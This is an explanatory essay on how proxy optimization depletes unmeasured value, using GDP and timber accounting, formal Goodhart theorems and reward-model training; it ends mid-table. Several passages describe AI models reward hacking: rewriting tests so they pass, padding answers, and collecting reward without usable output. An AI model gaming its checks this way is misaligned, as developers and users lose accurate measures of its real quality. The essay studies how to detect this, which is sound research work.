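# Detecting when proxy optimization starts consuming unmeasured value

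## Proxies, slack and stocks: the basic ideas

Proxy optimization means improving a measured score that stands in for something harder to measure. For example, governments pursue growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, and AI developers train models to earn a numerical reward. Such scores can rise because the optimizer is removing waste, which harms no one, or because it is depleting something that people value but the score omits. In practice, it is hard to tell from outside when the optimizer has run out of waste to remove and started depleting what people value.

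Economists encountered this problem in national accounts. A country can raise its GDP by cutting down its forests, because conventional accounts count the timber as income but don't subtract the lost trees. Indonesia is the standard example. Its GDP grew by 7.7% a year from 1970 to 1984, but Repetto's *What Can Policymakers Learn From Natural Resource Accounting?* puts growth at only 3.9% after subtracting the estimated loss of petroleum, timber and soil. The original study, the World Resources Institute's *Wasting Assets*, warned of "illusory gains in current income and permanent losses in wealth".

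Indonesia's standing timber stock fell by about 4% over the period, from 21,713 to 20,832 million cubic metres. Loggers took only 10 to 26 million cubic metres a year, well below the forest's annual growth of 52 million. Deforestation, which the accounts list separately from harvesting, removed another 99 to 108 million a year. Someone tracking only timber sales would have wrongly attributed the decline to logging.

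The same question arises when a language model's reward climbs during training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on competition mathematics and rewarded correct answers. The reward did not measure whether the models declined unanswerable questions, and training cut the rate at which they did so, in some cases by more than 80%. Afterwards, none of the four declined more than 16% of such questions on any of three test sets.

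### The path to the frontier

A *proxy* is the measured objective used to score an optimizer, in place of everything its designer values. *Constructing Goodhart*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the story of Soviet nail factories whose proxy was the number of nails they made. The number of nails is a *measured attribute*, a valued feature of the outcome that the proxy counts. Size and strength are *unmeasured attributes*, which customers also value but the proxy leaves out. A factory can make more nails without changing their size by adding machines, or it can use a smaller mould and make more but smaller nails.

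Whether the smaller mould does harm depends on where the factory starts. If it has been making giant, useless nails, shrinking them improves both their number and their size. Such a factory has *slack*, meaning it can improve measured attributes without giving up anything else of value. Once its managers have made every such improvement, the factory is on the *frontier*, the set of outcomes at which no attribute can improve without another getting worse.

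From there, the factory can make more nails only by making them worse. *Drawdown* is a fall in an unmeasured attribute that makes possible a gain in the proxy, and *drawdown onset* is the point at which it begins. Total value may still be rising then, since a factory that makes a few superb nails might serve its customers better by making many good ones. The *net-loss point* comes later, when further gains in the proxy start to lower total value.

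An exchange in the comments under the essay supplies the arithmetic. Let x be the measured attribute, y the unmeasured one, and x + y the total value, and let resources limit the factory to outcomes where x² + y² is at most 2. The frontier is then an arc of a circle. Suppose the factory starts well inside it and reaches it at x = 0.6:

| Stage | x (the proxy) | y (unmeasured) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
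| Start, with slack | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Frontier reached: drawdown onset | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 |
| Net-loss point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Further along the frontier | 1.30 | 0.56 | 1.86 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 1.41 | 0.00 | 1.41 |

On the arc, a small increase in x reduces y by x/y times that increase. This ratio is about 0.47 at drawdown onset, exactly 1 at the net-loss point, and 2.3 when x reaches 1.3. Because x rises throughout, someone who sees only x cannot tell when either point has passed.

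JustinShovelain (2020), in *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, describes the general shape of such a path. Far from the frontier, many changes help on every criterion. Such changes grow scarcer as the system approaches the frontier, and after that the system moves along it, gaining on some criteria and losing on others. In job negotiations, for example, employer and candidate often look first for terms that suit them both, then haggle over salary. JustinShovelain also predicted that the world would move towards competitiveness and away from humanity's values.

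Ozzie Gooen asked in the comments why it should. Another commenter added that the picture alone allows a slide in either direction, or back and forth, and JustinShovelain agreed that the direction came from a separate assumption about what tends to spread. The objection is sound, but it matters less for an optimizer that pursues only a proxy, because the scoring sets the direction. It still applies to a country, where voters and ministries push several ways at once. A third commenter, toonalfrink, observed that a system with no room left in two attributes may have plenty once someone counts a third, so whether any slack is left always depends on which attributes are counted.

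Real training runs can also depart from the picture by reducing an unmeasured attribute while slack remains. Shi and colleagues repeated their training with 10% of the problems made unanswerable and a reward for replying "I don't know" to those. Three of the four models then declined between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable test questions; the smallest model barely recovered. For those three, accuracy fell by at most five percentage points on four benchmarks of solvable problems, and by three to eight on a fifth that has only 40 questions. So in the first run they had lost a habit of declining that they could have kept with little loss of accuracy. They probably lost it because "I don't know" earns nothing on a solvable problem, while a guess sometimes earns the point.

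### Stocks, flows and what they are worth

A *stock* is an amount held at one moment, and a *flow* is what enters or leaves it over a period. Standing timber is a stock, for example, and the timber felled in a year is a flow. Repetto relates the two with an identity in which opening stock plus additions minus reductions equals closing stock. Indonesia's timber stock at the start of 1970 was 21,713 million cubic metres. Growth and replanting added 53 million that year, and harvest, deforestation and degradation removed 116 million, leaving roughly 21,651 million. We can treat a model's readiness to decline a question as a stock in this sense, since it has a level at every moment of training and each round of training may raise or lower it.

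*Depletion* is the loss in value of a stock caused by using it up, as when a company mines ore that nothing will replace. For stocks that grow, the official definition counts only extraction beyond growth, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Consistency with the 2025 SNA update issues* (2026), a draft note on the new international standard for national accounts. Under that definition, Indonesia's logging alone would not have counted as depletion.

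Using up a stock need not make anyone poorer. Repetto imagines a farmer who sells the timber in his woods. If he builds a barn with the money, he has exchanged one asset for another that he values more. If he spends it on a winter holiday, he is poorer. National income rises in both cases. To tell them apart, an accountant has to value the timber and the barn in the same units, but many stocks have no market price. The accountant can instead use a *shadow price*, which is what one more unit of something adds to total welfare, whether or not it has a market price. A hectare of mangrove that nobody would buy still has a positive shadow price if it protects a village from floods. In the table above, x and y both had a shadow price of 1, so the net loss began when gaining a unit of x meant losing more than a unit of y.

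*Genuine savings*, also called adjusted net savings, applies this reasoning to a whole country. It starts with the country's net saving, subtracts resource depletion and pollution damage, and adds investment in people. A country with net saving of $10 billion, depletion of $8 billion, pollution damage of $3 billion and education spending of $4 billion has genuine savings of $3 billion. According to UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics, a negative figure means, in theory, that future welfare must decline.

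### How reward training works

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to score higher. For a language model, developers start with a network already trained on a large amount of text. This model, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scorer is a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which one they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the scorer is an automatic checker, such as a program that runs tests on code or compares a final answer with the known solution. Both scorers are proxies. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's scores are at best correlated with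 usefulness. A checker that looks only at final answers cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

Many recipes restrain the training with a penalty. The algorithm maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where *KL divergence* measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from a reference model's, usually the model as it stood at the start, and β sets how much that movement costs. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to half of some set of questions and the trained model answers "yes" to 90%. The KL divergence is then 0.37, in natural-log units. *Policy entropy*, which measures how spread out a model's choices are, drops from 0.69 to 0.33; a model that nearly always did the same thing would score close to zero. A model that had moved to 10% "yes" would show exactly the same two figures, so neither can tell an observer whether the answers got better.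 Developers use the penalty to discourage exploitation of the scorer, though some recent recipes omit it, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

Low entropy can do harm that the reward does not measure. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test on 30 mathematics problems in which training raised a model's success rate on a single try by 2.1 percentage points, but the untrained model solved more problems when given 64 tries at each. The sample is very small, but *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same reversal on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

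*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on a reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests so that they always pass. To detect this, developers need a *held-out measure*, a measure of quality that the optimizer isn't rewarded for, such as a fresh set of tests that the model never sees. Lambert describes the usual pattern, in which training reward keeps climbing while quality in actual use peaks and then declines. Unlike an overfitted model, which memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones, a model that hacks its reward also gets better at earning reward on new examples, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality. The curves that engineers watch by default may not show the decline. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that reward can rise and KL divergence stay within its limit while quality falls,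 and that only a separate evaluation exposes the fall.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data is apt to break down when somebody leans on it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

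- **Regressional:** whoever selects for a high score also selects for lucky errors in the score, so the goal turns out lower than the score suggests.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link between score and goal.
- **Adversarial:** another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the score.

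The categories sort failures by how the link between proxy and goal breaks, so the same category can include failures with and without drawdown. Only the regressional variant is purely an error of measurement. If the noise stays roughly constant in size, more selection still tends to improve the goal, just by less than the score indicates. Each of the others can involve either a misleading measurement alone or real drawdown. In an extremal failure, a wind gauge may read low in a gale without affecting the wind, or nails may become so small that they no longer hold wood. A teacher who alters grades breaks the causal link without changing what the pupils know, whereas the factory's smaller mould changes both the count and the nails. In the adversarial variant, an agent may merely fake a number or may make the underlying problem worse. People in colonial India supposedly bred cobras to collect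 a British bounty on dead ones, which left the country with more cobras than before.

### Stagnation, drawdown and inflated scores

Suppose mathematics results rise by ten points at each of three schools. The first found better textbooks and still teaches music as before. The second moved hours from music to mathematics. At the third, somebody leaked the exam. People who write about Goodhart's law often don't distinguish between these cases.

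At the school with new textbooks, music has stayed the same. The score now rises faster than the overall quality of the education, which can look suspicious, but nobody has lost anything. The school that moved its hours has a drawdown. Identifying a drawdown requires evidence that the unmeasured attribute fell and that its fall contributed to the gain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) provides some evidence of both. Training on mathematics with an automatic checker made a model more accurate but worse calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its actual success less well. Its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Existing methods that repaired the calibration lowered accuracy, as one would expect if there were a trade-off between the two.

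The leaked exam is an example of a score inflated by a flaw in the scorer. A familiar example in AI is answer length. Reward models learn from human raters, who tend to prefer longer answers, so models trained on their scores learn to pad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which scorers gave higher marks to longer reasoning steps even when the logic stayed the same. The extra marks don't reflect better quality, and earning them need not reduce any other ability. But padding does waste the reader's time, so it can become a form of drawdown.

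A held-out measure does not always show which case one is looking at. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small experiment on legal reasoning, a model learned to collect its reward without giving usable answers. Accuracy on 84 held-out items dropped sharply, which could be mistaken for a lost skill, but the entire drop came from a fall of 79 percentage points in the share of responses in the required format. When the model did answer, its accuracy was about ten points higher than before, although it answered so rarely that this is weak evidence. The user is no better off, but the remedy is different because the skill is probably still there and the reward needs fixing.

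## How a partial objective comes to consume what it leaves out

The nail factory is a single invented case, so the decline in its total value could depend on the numbers chosen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a more general model, in which a person gives a powerful optimizer an objective that covers only part of what the person values. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing every such objective eventually does harm.

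### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about. Total value is a function U of all L attributes and increases with each one. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if a constraint function C is at most zero, and C also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The optimizer starts from a given state and moves continuously through feasible states until its proxy score is as high as resources allow, or the score grows without limit if nothing stops it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route, so their results cover any training algorithm. But Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the results concern only the long run, so predicting how soon problems will arise requires further assumptions.

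The running example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares is capped at 100 to represent users' limited attention and the limited space on a screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement. In simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time total value eventually dropped below its starting level.

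### Why unmeasured attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 concerns where the optimizer ends up. If it settles on some final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its floor there.

Suppose the recommender has settled on a state in which diversity is still above its floor. Raising any attribute takes resources, so lowering diversity slightly would free some to increase revenue. The score would go up, because the proxy counts revenue and ignores diversity. The recommender therefore hadn't reached its highest score and would not have settled there. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes the same diversion as a shift of effort towards whatever the evaluator looks at.

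Total value doesn't appear in this proof, so Theorem 1 alone cannot establish harm. An unmeasured attribute might be worth so little that depleting it is the right choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this point and address harm in Theorem 2.

Theorem 2 depends on a condition called compactness. For every amount of value u, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set, which means a set that includes its own boundary and does not go on forever in any direction. Pushing the world far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Under this condition, for any level of value, however low, fully optimizing a partial objective brings total value down to that level or below, provided the floor of an unmeasured attribute is low enough.

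The proof starts with the feasible states worth at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its members has the highest proxy score. If an unmeasured attribute in that state is still above its floor, the optimizer can reach a higher score by lowering it and raising a measured one. No state worth u or more has a higher score, so the new state must be worth less than u. The converse also holds. If the set is not compact, there is some proxy that an optimizer can push to its maximum while total value keeps returning to a decent level.

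Neth gives an example of such a failure. Let x and y share a budget of 5, let total value be x + 2y, and let the proxy be y. However far x falls, giving up another unit of it adds a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes total value. Compactness rules such cases out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that compactness holds if, among other conditions, the value gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute, which they call its *sensitivity*, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

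Neth also argues that the condition is too weak, because the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are deep, and in practice they may not be. Neth considers it too strong as well, because it excludes any value function with a worst possible level, and partial objectives can do damage even when value has a lower limit. Neth's replacement, "Actual Balance", requires that some unmeasured attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Given Theorem 1, an optimizer that settles must then leave total value lower than it was at the start.

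Both criticisms seem right, but neither affects Theorem 1, which is the more useful result for detection because it identifies what will fall. How much the fall matters depends on the floors, the starting point and the value function, and someone observing the proxy doesn't know any of these.

### A worked example

Take the recommender's constraint, put all the floors at zero, and start with revenue and engagement at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. The squares add up to 80, so there is slack. Suppose the system first raises revenue and engagement without touching the other two, then trades along the frontier, keeping each pair equal:

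| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with slack | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| Slack ends; drawdown onset | 3.74 | 6.00 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Net-loss point | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| Further along the frontier | 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.00 | 19.48 |
| Back to the starting value | 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
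| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Slack ends when revenue and engagement reach 3.74, because the squares then add up to exactly 100. Drawdown begins with the next step. The two coincide here, but the end of slack depends on which states are feasible, while the onset of drawdown depends on what the optimizer does. A system that stopped at 3.74 would have used up its slack without any drawdown.

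The net-loss point comes later, at 5. Between 3.74 and 5, diversity and well-being together lose 2.00 while revenue and engagement gain 2.52, a net gain of 0.52. An alarm that stopped the system at drawdown onset would deprive users of that gain. Missing the net-loss point is far worse. By the time the proxy reaches 14, the whole gain is gone, and the last 1% of improvement in the proxy takes away another 1.86.

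Sensitivities explain where the net-loss point falls. In this example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and 0.08 for diversity, so moving resources towards revenue adds value. When all four attributes are at level 5, each has a sensitivity of 0.10, and beyond that point resources add more value when they go to diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes improves total value near the starting state, as long as the optimizer wastes nothing. They suggest repeatedly replacing the proxy as sensitivities change. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on total value, and that people adopt proxies because they can't do that.

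The example also bears on what counts as a bad outcome, because a system can pass a net-loss point and still end with more total value than it started with. If all four attributes had started at 2 and the system had again used up its slack first, total value would have risen from 8 to 17.56 and then fallen to 14.14. The designers might well have been pleased, although the system would have passed a net-loss point when revenue and engagement reached 6.78. From the original start, total value ends below its initial 16 even though Actual Balance fails, since with diversity at zero the other three attributes could be 5.77 each, for a total of 17.32. So although Actual Balance guarantees a loss, a loss can also happen without it.

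Counting every attribute would not fully solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything people value but weight it differently than people do. It proves that if any point on the frontier is bad, some proxy of this kind leads an optimizer to it. Suppose the recommender's designers count all four attributes but give revenue and engagement ten times the weight of the others. The system then ends with 7.04 of each heavily weighted attribute and 0.70 of each of the others, for a total value of 15.48, which is again less than at the start. The proof shows only that harmful weights exist, not how often designers would pick them. This failure is easier to notice, because the designers measure diversity and well-being and can see them fall.

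### Slack first, drawdown second?

The table assumes that the system uses up its slack before it lowers diversity or well-being, but the basic model doesn't require this order. The optimizer may lower an unmeasured attribute at any time, provided it eventually reaches a high proxy score.

For example, it could go in a straight line from the start to the state with revenue and engagement at 7 and the others at 1, losing a unit of diversity and of well-being for every unit of revenue and engagement it gains. Total value stays at 16 throughout. When all four attributes reach 4, their squares add up to only 64, which leaves more slack than at the start. The early losses are therefore unnecessary, because revenue could have risen without them. But if a single change raises revenue and reduces diversity, as when a recommender shows everyone the same few hits, users still lose the diversity. Somebody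 who saw only revenue and engagement would see them rise from 2 to 7 in both cases.

The worst case is much worse than a straight line. An optimizer might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately. They found this result unsatisfying, so they added the assumption that the optimizer is *efficient*. A state is efficiently reachable only if no other feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy while changing some attribute less and no attribute more. While slack remains, an efficient optimizer cannot lower diversity, because it could restore some of that diversity and keep the same score. The order in the table follows from this assumption.

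Real training can violate it, as when Shi and colleagues' models stopped declining unanswerable questions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the proxy without changing quality. So an observer can't assume the unmeasured attributes are still intact just because training is at an early stage or obvious waste remains.

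### Does the model describe real systems?

Some critics think the model assumes too much of its conclusion. If value and cost both rise with every attribute, trade-offs are inevitable. The theorems describe what happens once trade-offs arise, but they don't show how common trade-offs are in the world.

A more specific objection is to the assumption that the optimizer can set each attribute separately. Real systems choose actions, and one action usually affects many attributes at once, so the things people value tend to rise and fall together. A recommender that makes its users miserable may lose them and the revenue they bring. Changing one attribute without changing the others takes skill, and the better the proxy, the more skill this takes. On this view, a system of limited ability can safely pursue a proxy that is close enough to what people want.

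Suppose that, in the example, the available actions can't push diversity and well-being below 3. The system then finishes with revenue and engagement at 6.40 and total value at 18.81, above the starting 16. The complaint therefore greatly weakens the prediction of disaster, but it changes the problem of detection much less, because drawdown onset and the net-loss point don't move. This floor may also be temporary, because a more capable system could find ways to make money from unhappy users. Whether proxies will improve as fast as the systems that pursue them is an empirical question that the model doesn't address.

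Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, questions whether extreme outcomes are always bad. He imagines a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends on one of two squares at opposite ends, without knowing which. The robot assigns a slightly higher probability to the left square. Its best policy is to stay on that square, because walking back and forth wastes turns. Even someone who favours the other square would have agreed to this policy before knowing which square the robot would consider more likely. Armstrong argues that such behaviour alarms people because their real values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both. When he gives the robot's rewards mildly diminishing returns, it keeps visiting both squares.

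The model supports this, with a qualification. If we replace the limit on the squares with a limit of 20 on the plain sum, the recommender reaches the frontier at (4, 4, 6, 6) and ends at (10, 10, 0, 0), with a total value of 20 at both points. Diversity and well-being fall to zero, as Theorem 1 requires, but there is no net-loss point. Theorem 2 doesn't apply because compactness fails. Total value was also a plain sum in the original example, but the system ended in a loss there because each extra unit of revenue used up more of the limit than the last. Drawdown is harmless in this way only when resource use is linear as well as value, which seems rare when the resource is something like human attention.

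Armstrong's argument also depends on the robot including the true objective among the candidates it considers, without putting it at a disadvantage. He thinks meeting this condition is probably the most important problem to solve. An optimizer with a partial proxy doesn't meet it, because the proxy is the only objective it considers.

### When is over-optimization useless, and when is it harmful?

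*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a statistical model in which the measure is the goal plus a discrepancy, and optimization means keeping only the options with the highest measured scores. Beyond some point, stricter selection may stop helping the goal (a *weak* Goodhart effect) or start making it worse (a *strong* one). Which effect occurs depends largely on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large errors occur.

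Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* case, in which the measure stops being informative among the top options but the goal keeps improving anyway. Four of the cases in the two papers are:

| Goal | Discrepancy | Average goal as selection gets stricter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level | Weak |
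| Normal | Normal, and less variable than the goal | Keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure fades | Benign |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection | Strong |
| No lower limit | Power law, with the longest tails for the worst outcomes | Eventually falls without limit | Strong |

When errors follow a power law, a few are far larger than the typical one. An option that does poorly on the goal needs a larger error to reach a very high score than an option that does well. The amount by which errors exceed a high threshold also tends to grow in proportion to that threshold. So among the top scorers, options that do worse on the goal tend to have higher scores.

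El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These are rules of thumb for long-tailed errors. In a case where the goal also had a power-law tail, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million options, although the rule would have put the limit near one in 256.

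El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose designers underestimate how much users' tastes will drift towards whatever they are shown. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measured and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest actual satisfaction was 56,539, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction achieved an actual satisfaction of only 986. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about practice.

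The statistical setting differs from a model of limited resources because nothing in it gets used up. A strong Goodhart effect there means that the selector picked bad options, which can happen without any drawdown. Drawdown can also happen when the discrepancy between proxy and value has no long tail. In the recommender example, the discrepancy is minus the sum of diversity and well-being, and always lies between −14.14 and 0. Value still falls because the constraint ties the discrepancy to the measure, whereas most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

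Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and find a case in which the goal collapses faster when the tail of the discrepancy is lighter, the opposite of what the earlier results suggest. Light tails are therefore not proof of safety. The benign case also shows that a correlation can fade without harm, so someone who found that a model's reward and human ratings no longer moved together late in training would still have to check whether the ratings were rising or falling.

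### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose an observer has a complete and exact record of revenue and engagement. Could any analysis of that record show whether the gains come from reducing diversity and well-being?

Revenue and engagement alone can't show whether a platform is drawing down diversity and well-being. Two platforms could both start at (2, 2, 6, 6) and raise revenue and engagement to 7 at the same pace. One has more resources, so its squares can add up to 170 instead of 100, and it reaches 7 without lowering diversity or well-being. The other runs out of slack when revenue and engagement reach 3.74, and it gets from there to 7 by lowering diversity and well-being.

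| Revenue and engagement (each) | Total value if the limit is 170 | Total value if the limit is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| 3.74 | 19.48 | 19.48 |
| 5.00 | 22.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.00 | 24.00 | 19.48 |
| 7.00 | 26.00 | 16.00 |

The two platforms have identical measured histories, so any calculation that uses only those histories, whether a growth rate, a trend break or the output of a neural network, must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them. A randomized test that raises the alarm with probability p on one platform does so with the same probability on the other, so its false-alarm rate on the richer platform is p and its miss rate on the poorer one is 1 − p. These rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip that ignored the data. More frequent or more precise readings of revenue would not help to tell the platforms apart.

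Progress may usually slow down when the easy gains are gone, in which case two such platforms would rarely keep the same pace. But the observer has to know this already, because it can't be learned from the scores.

In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for inflated rewards. Any pattern of observed rewards could come from either an honest model or one exploiting the scorer, so no detector that sees only those rewards can reliably tell the two apart. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* illustrates this with real answers.

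In their 2026 paper, the researchers collected 500 good answers and 500 exploitative ones. They chose only answers with high rewards, so the average rewards were close, at 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read the text, gave the two groups average scores of 0.78 and 0.34. An auditor trained on the reward model's internal representations separated them further, with averages of 0.89 and 0.21. The text and the internal representations therefore contained information that distinguished the groups, but the reward did not reflect it.

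### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can identify the point at which further optimization of a general-purpose AI system turns harmful. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, whether strong optimization helps or harms depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal. Developers can't know this discrepancy without writing down the true goal, and they can't write it down because human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many cases open. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

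The argument is convincing about exact prediction from the proxy alone. It is less convincing about harm being the default, a claim Maier and colleagues call plausible but do not prove. Developers can also learn something about a goal without writing it down, by asking people to judge particular outcomes, but such samples provide little information about the rare extremes that matter for the tail. Even the proposed remedy of stopping early requires some outside information, because nobody can tell whether a safety margin is wide enough without at least a rough idea of where the danger lies.

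### What a diagnostic has to add

Any method that distinguishes the two platforms must use something besides the measured scores. The four main candidates are a bound, a list of stocks, a structural assumption and a new measurement.

An observer who knows a tight enough limit on the scores can infer a loss in the ones that aren't measured. Suppose the squares of all four scores can't add up to more than 100. If revenue and engagement are each at 7, the squares of diversity and well-being can add up to at most 2, so the two scores themselves can also total at most 2. Their combined total started at 12, so they have lost at least 10. But if the observer knows only that the limit is no higher than 170, the same revenue and engagement scores are compatible with no loss. One stopping rule for reward training relies on a different kind of limit, on the angle between the proxy reward and the true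 one.

An observer who lists the stocks can keep an account of each one, as economists did for Indonesia's timber. These accounts can show a drawdown that the proxy does not reflect, but only in the listed stocks. If the observer lists diversity but forgets well-being, the system can deplete well-being unnoticed.

A structural assumption is one about how the optimizer or the world behaves. Assuming that the optimizer is efficient is an example, but it isn't enough here because the optimizers on both platforms are efficient. The observer would also need another assumption, such as that steady effort brings smaller gains once slack has run out. A slowdown would then warn that the slack is gone, but the warning would be only as reliable as that assumption.

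The most direct approach is to take a new measurement, such as a survey of users' well-being, which would return 6 on one platform and 1 on the other. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, AI developers often skip this separate evaluation during training or run it only on the final model. A fall in the survey result would still need an explanation because, as Neth notes, value can decline for reasons unrelated to the optimizer, and the effects of optimization may arrive late. The new measure must also not share the old one's flaws. Tian and colleagues prove that comparing the available scores with one another cannot reveal an exploit that raises them all by the same amount.

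## Falling returns as a sign that slack is gone

If gains in the proxy shrink as waste runs out, a slowdown in those gains can be a sign that the slack is gone. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) turns this intuition into a theorem and a rule for when to stop training. The rule compares each gain in the proxy with how much behaviour changed to produce it.

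### Why returns fall at a boundary

Suppose a feed shows gossip, news and spam. Its policy is the share of each kind of post it shows. The three shares add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle, and at each corner the feed shows only one kind of post. Gossip earns 2 clicks per post, news 1 and spam 0, while users get a value of 1 from gossip, 2 from news and 0 from spam. The developers reward clicks.

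From equal shares, the quickest way to gain clicks is to replace spam with gossip and leave news alone. Once the spam has gone, the feed can gain clicks only by replacing news with gossip:

| Stage | Gossip | News | Spam | Clicks per post | Value per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spam gone | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Clicks at maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

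The feed moves the same distance through the triangle in each stage, but it gains 0.67 clicks in the first and 0.33 in the second. The return halves at the edge of the triangle, where slack ends and value starts to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues extend this picture to environments in which actions affect what happens later. A policy is still a point, and its coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The points form a polytope, a many-dimensional version of the triangle. Its corners are policies that never randomize.

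A reward assigns a number to each action in each state, so we can represent it as a direction. The further a policy moves in that direction, the more reward it earns. We can measure the angle between two rewards after removing any part that no policy can affect. Rewards at an angle of zero rank all policies the same way. In the feed, the angle between clicks and value is 60 degrees.

An optimizer that always takes the steepest route starts inside the polytope and moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's, the true reward must rise too, just as someone walking north-east must get further north. When the optimizer reaches a boundary, it turns to follow the surface. Its return, the proxy gain per unit of movement, then falls, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. The optimizer turns again at further boundaries,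 and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the return never rises along such a route.

Slack therefore can't run out in the interior, where the policy can move in any direction. It ends at a boundary, though not necessarily the first one the policy reaches. For example, a feed that started with two kinds of spam might have none of one kind left but plenty of the other.

The true reward may also keep rising after a turn. If users had preferred gossip to news, the second stage would have helped them too, and the record of clicks would have been the same.

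### The stopping rule

To decide whether a turn is dangerous, an observer needs a limit on how far the true reward can be from the proxy. Call this angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that a step could lower some reward within θ of the proxy exactly when

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × size of the projected proxy reward.

The projected proxy reward is the proxy reward without the part that no policy can affect. Its size equals the return from moving straight in the proxy's direction, as the optimizer does in the interior. The rule is to stop before the first step whose return falls below the threshold.

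A step makes some angle with the proxy, and the true reward may lie up to θ further away, on the other side of the proxy. If the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees, the step may lower the true reward.

For example, let θ be 30 degrees and give both rewards a size of 1. The threshold is then 0.5. Suppose four successive steps bring returns of 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4:

| Proxy gain per unit moved | Angle between step and proxy | Worst case for true reward | Best case for true reward |
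|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0° | +0.87 | +1.00 |
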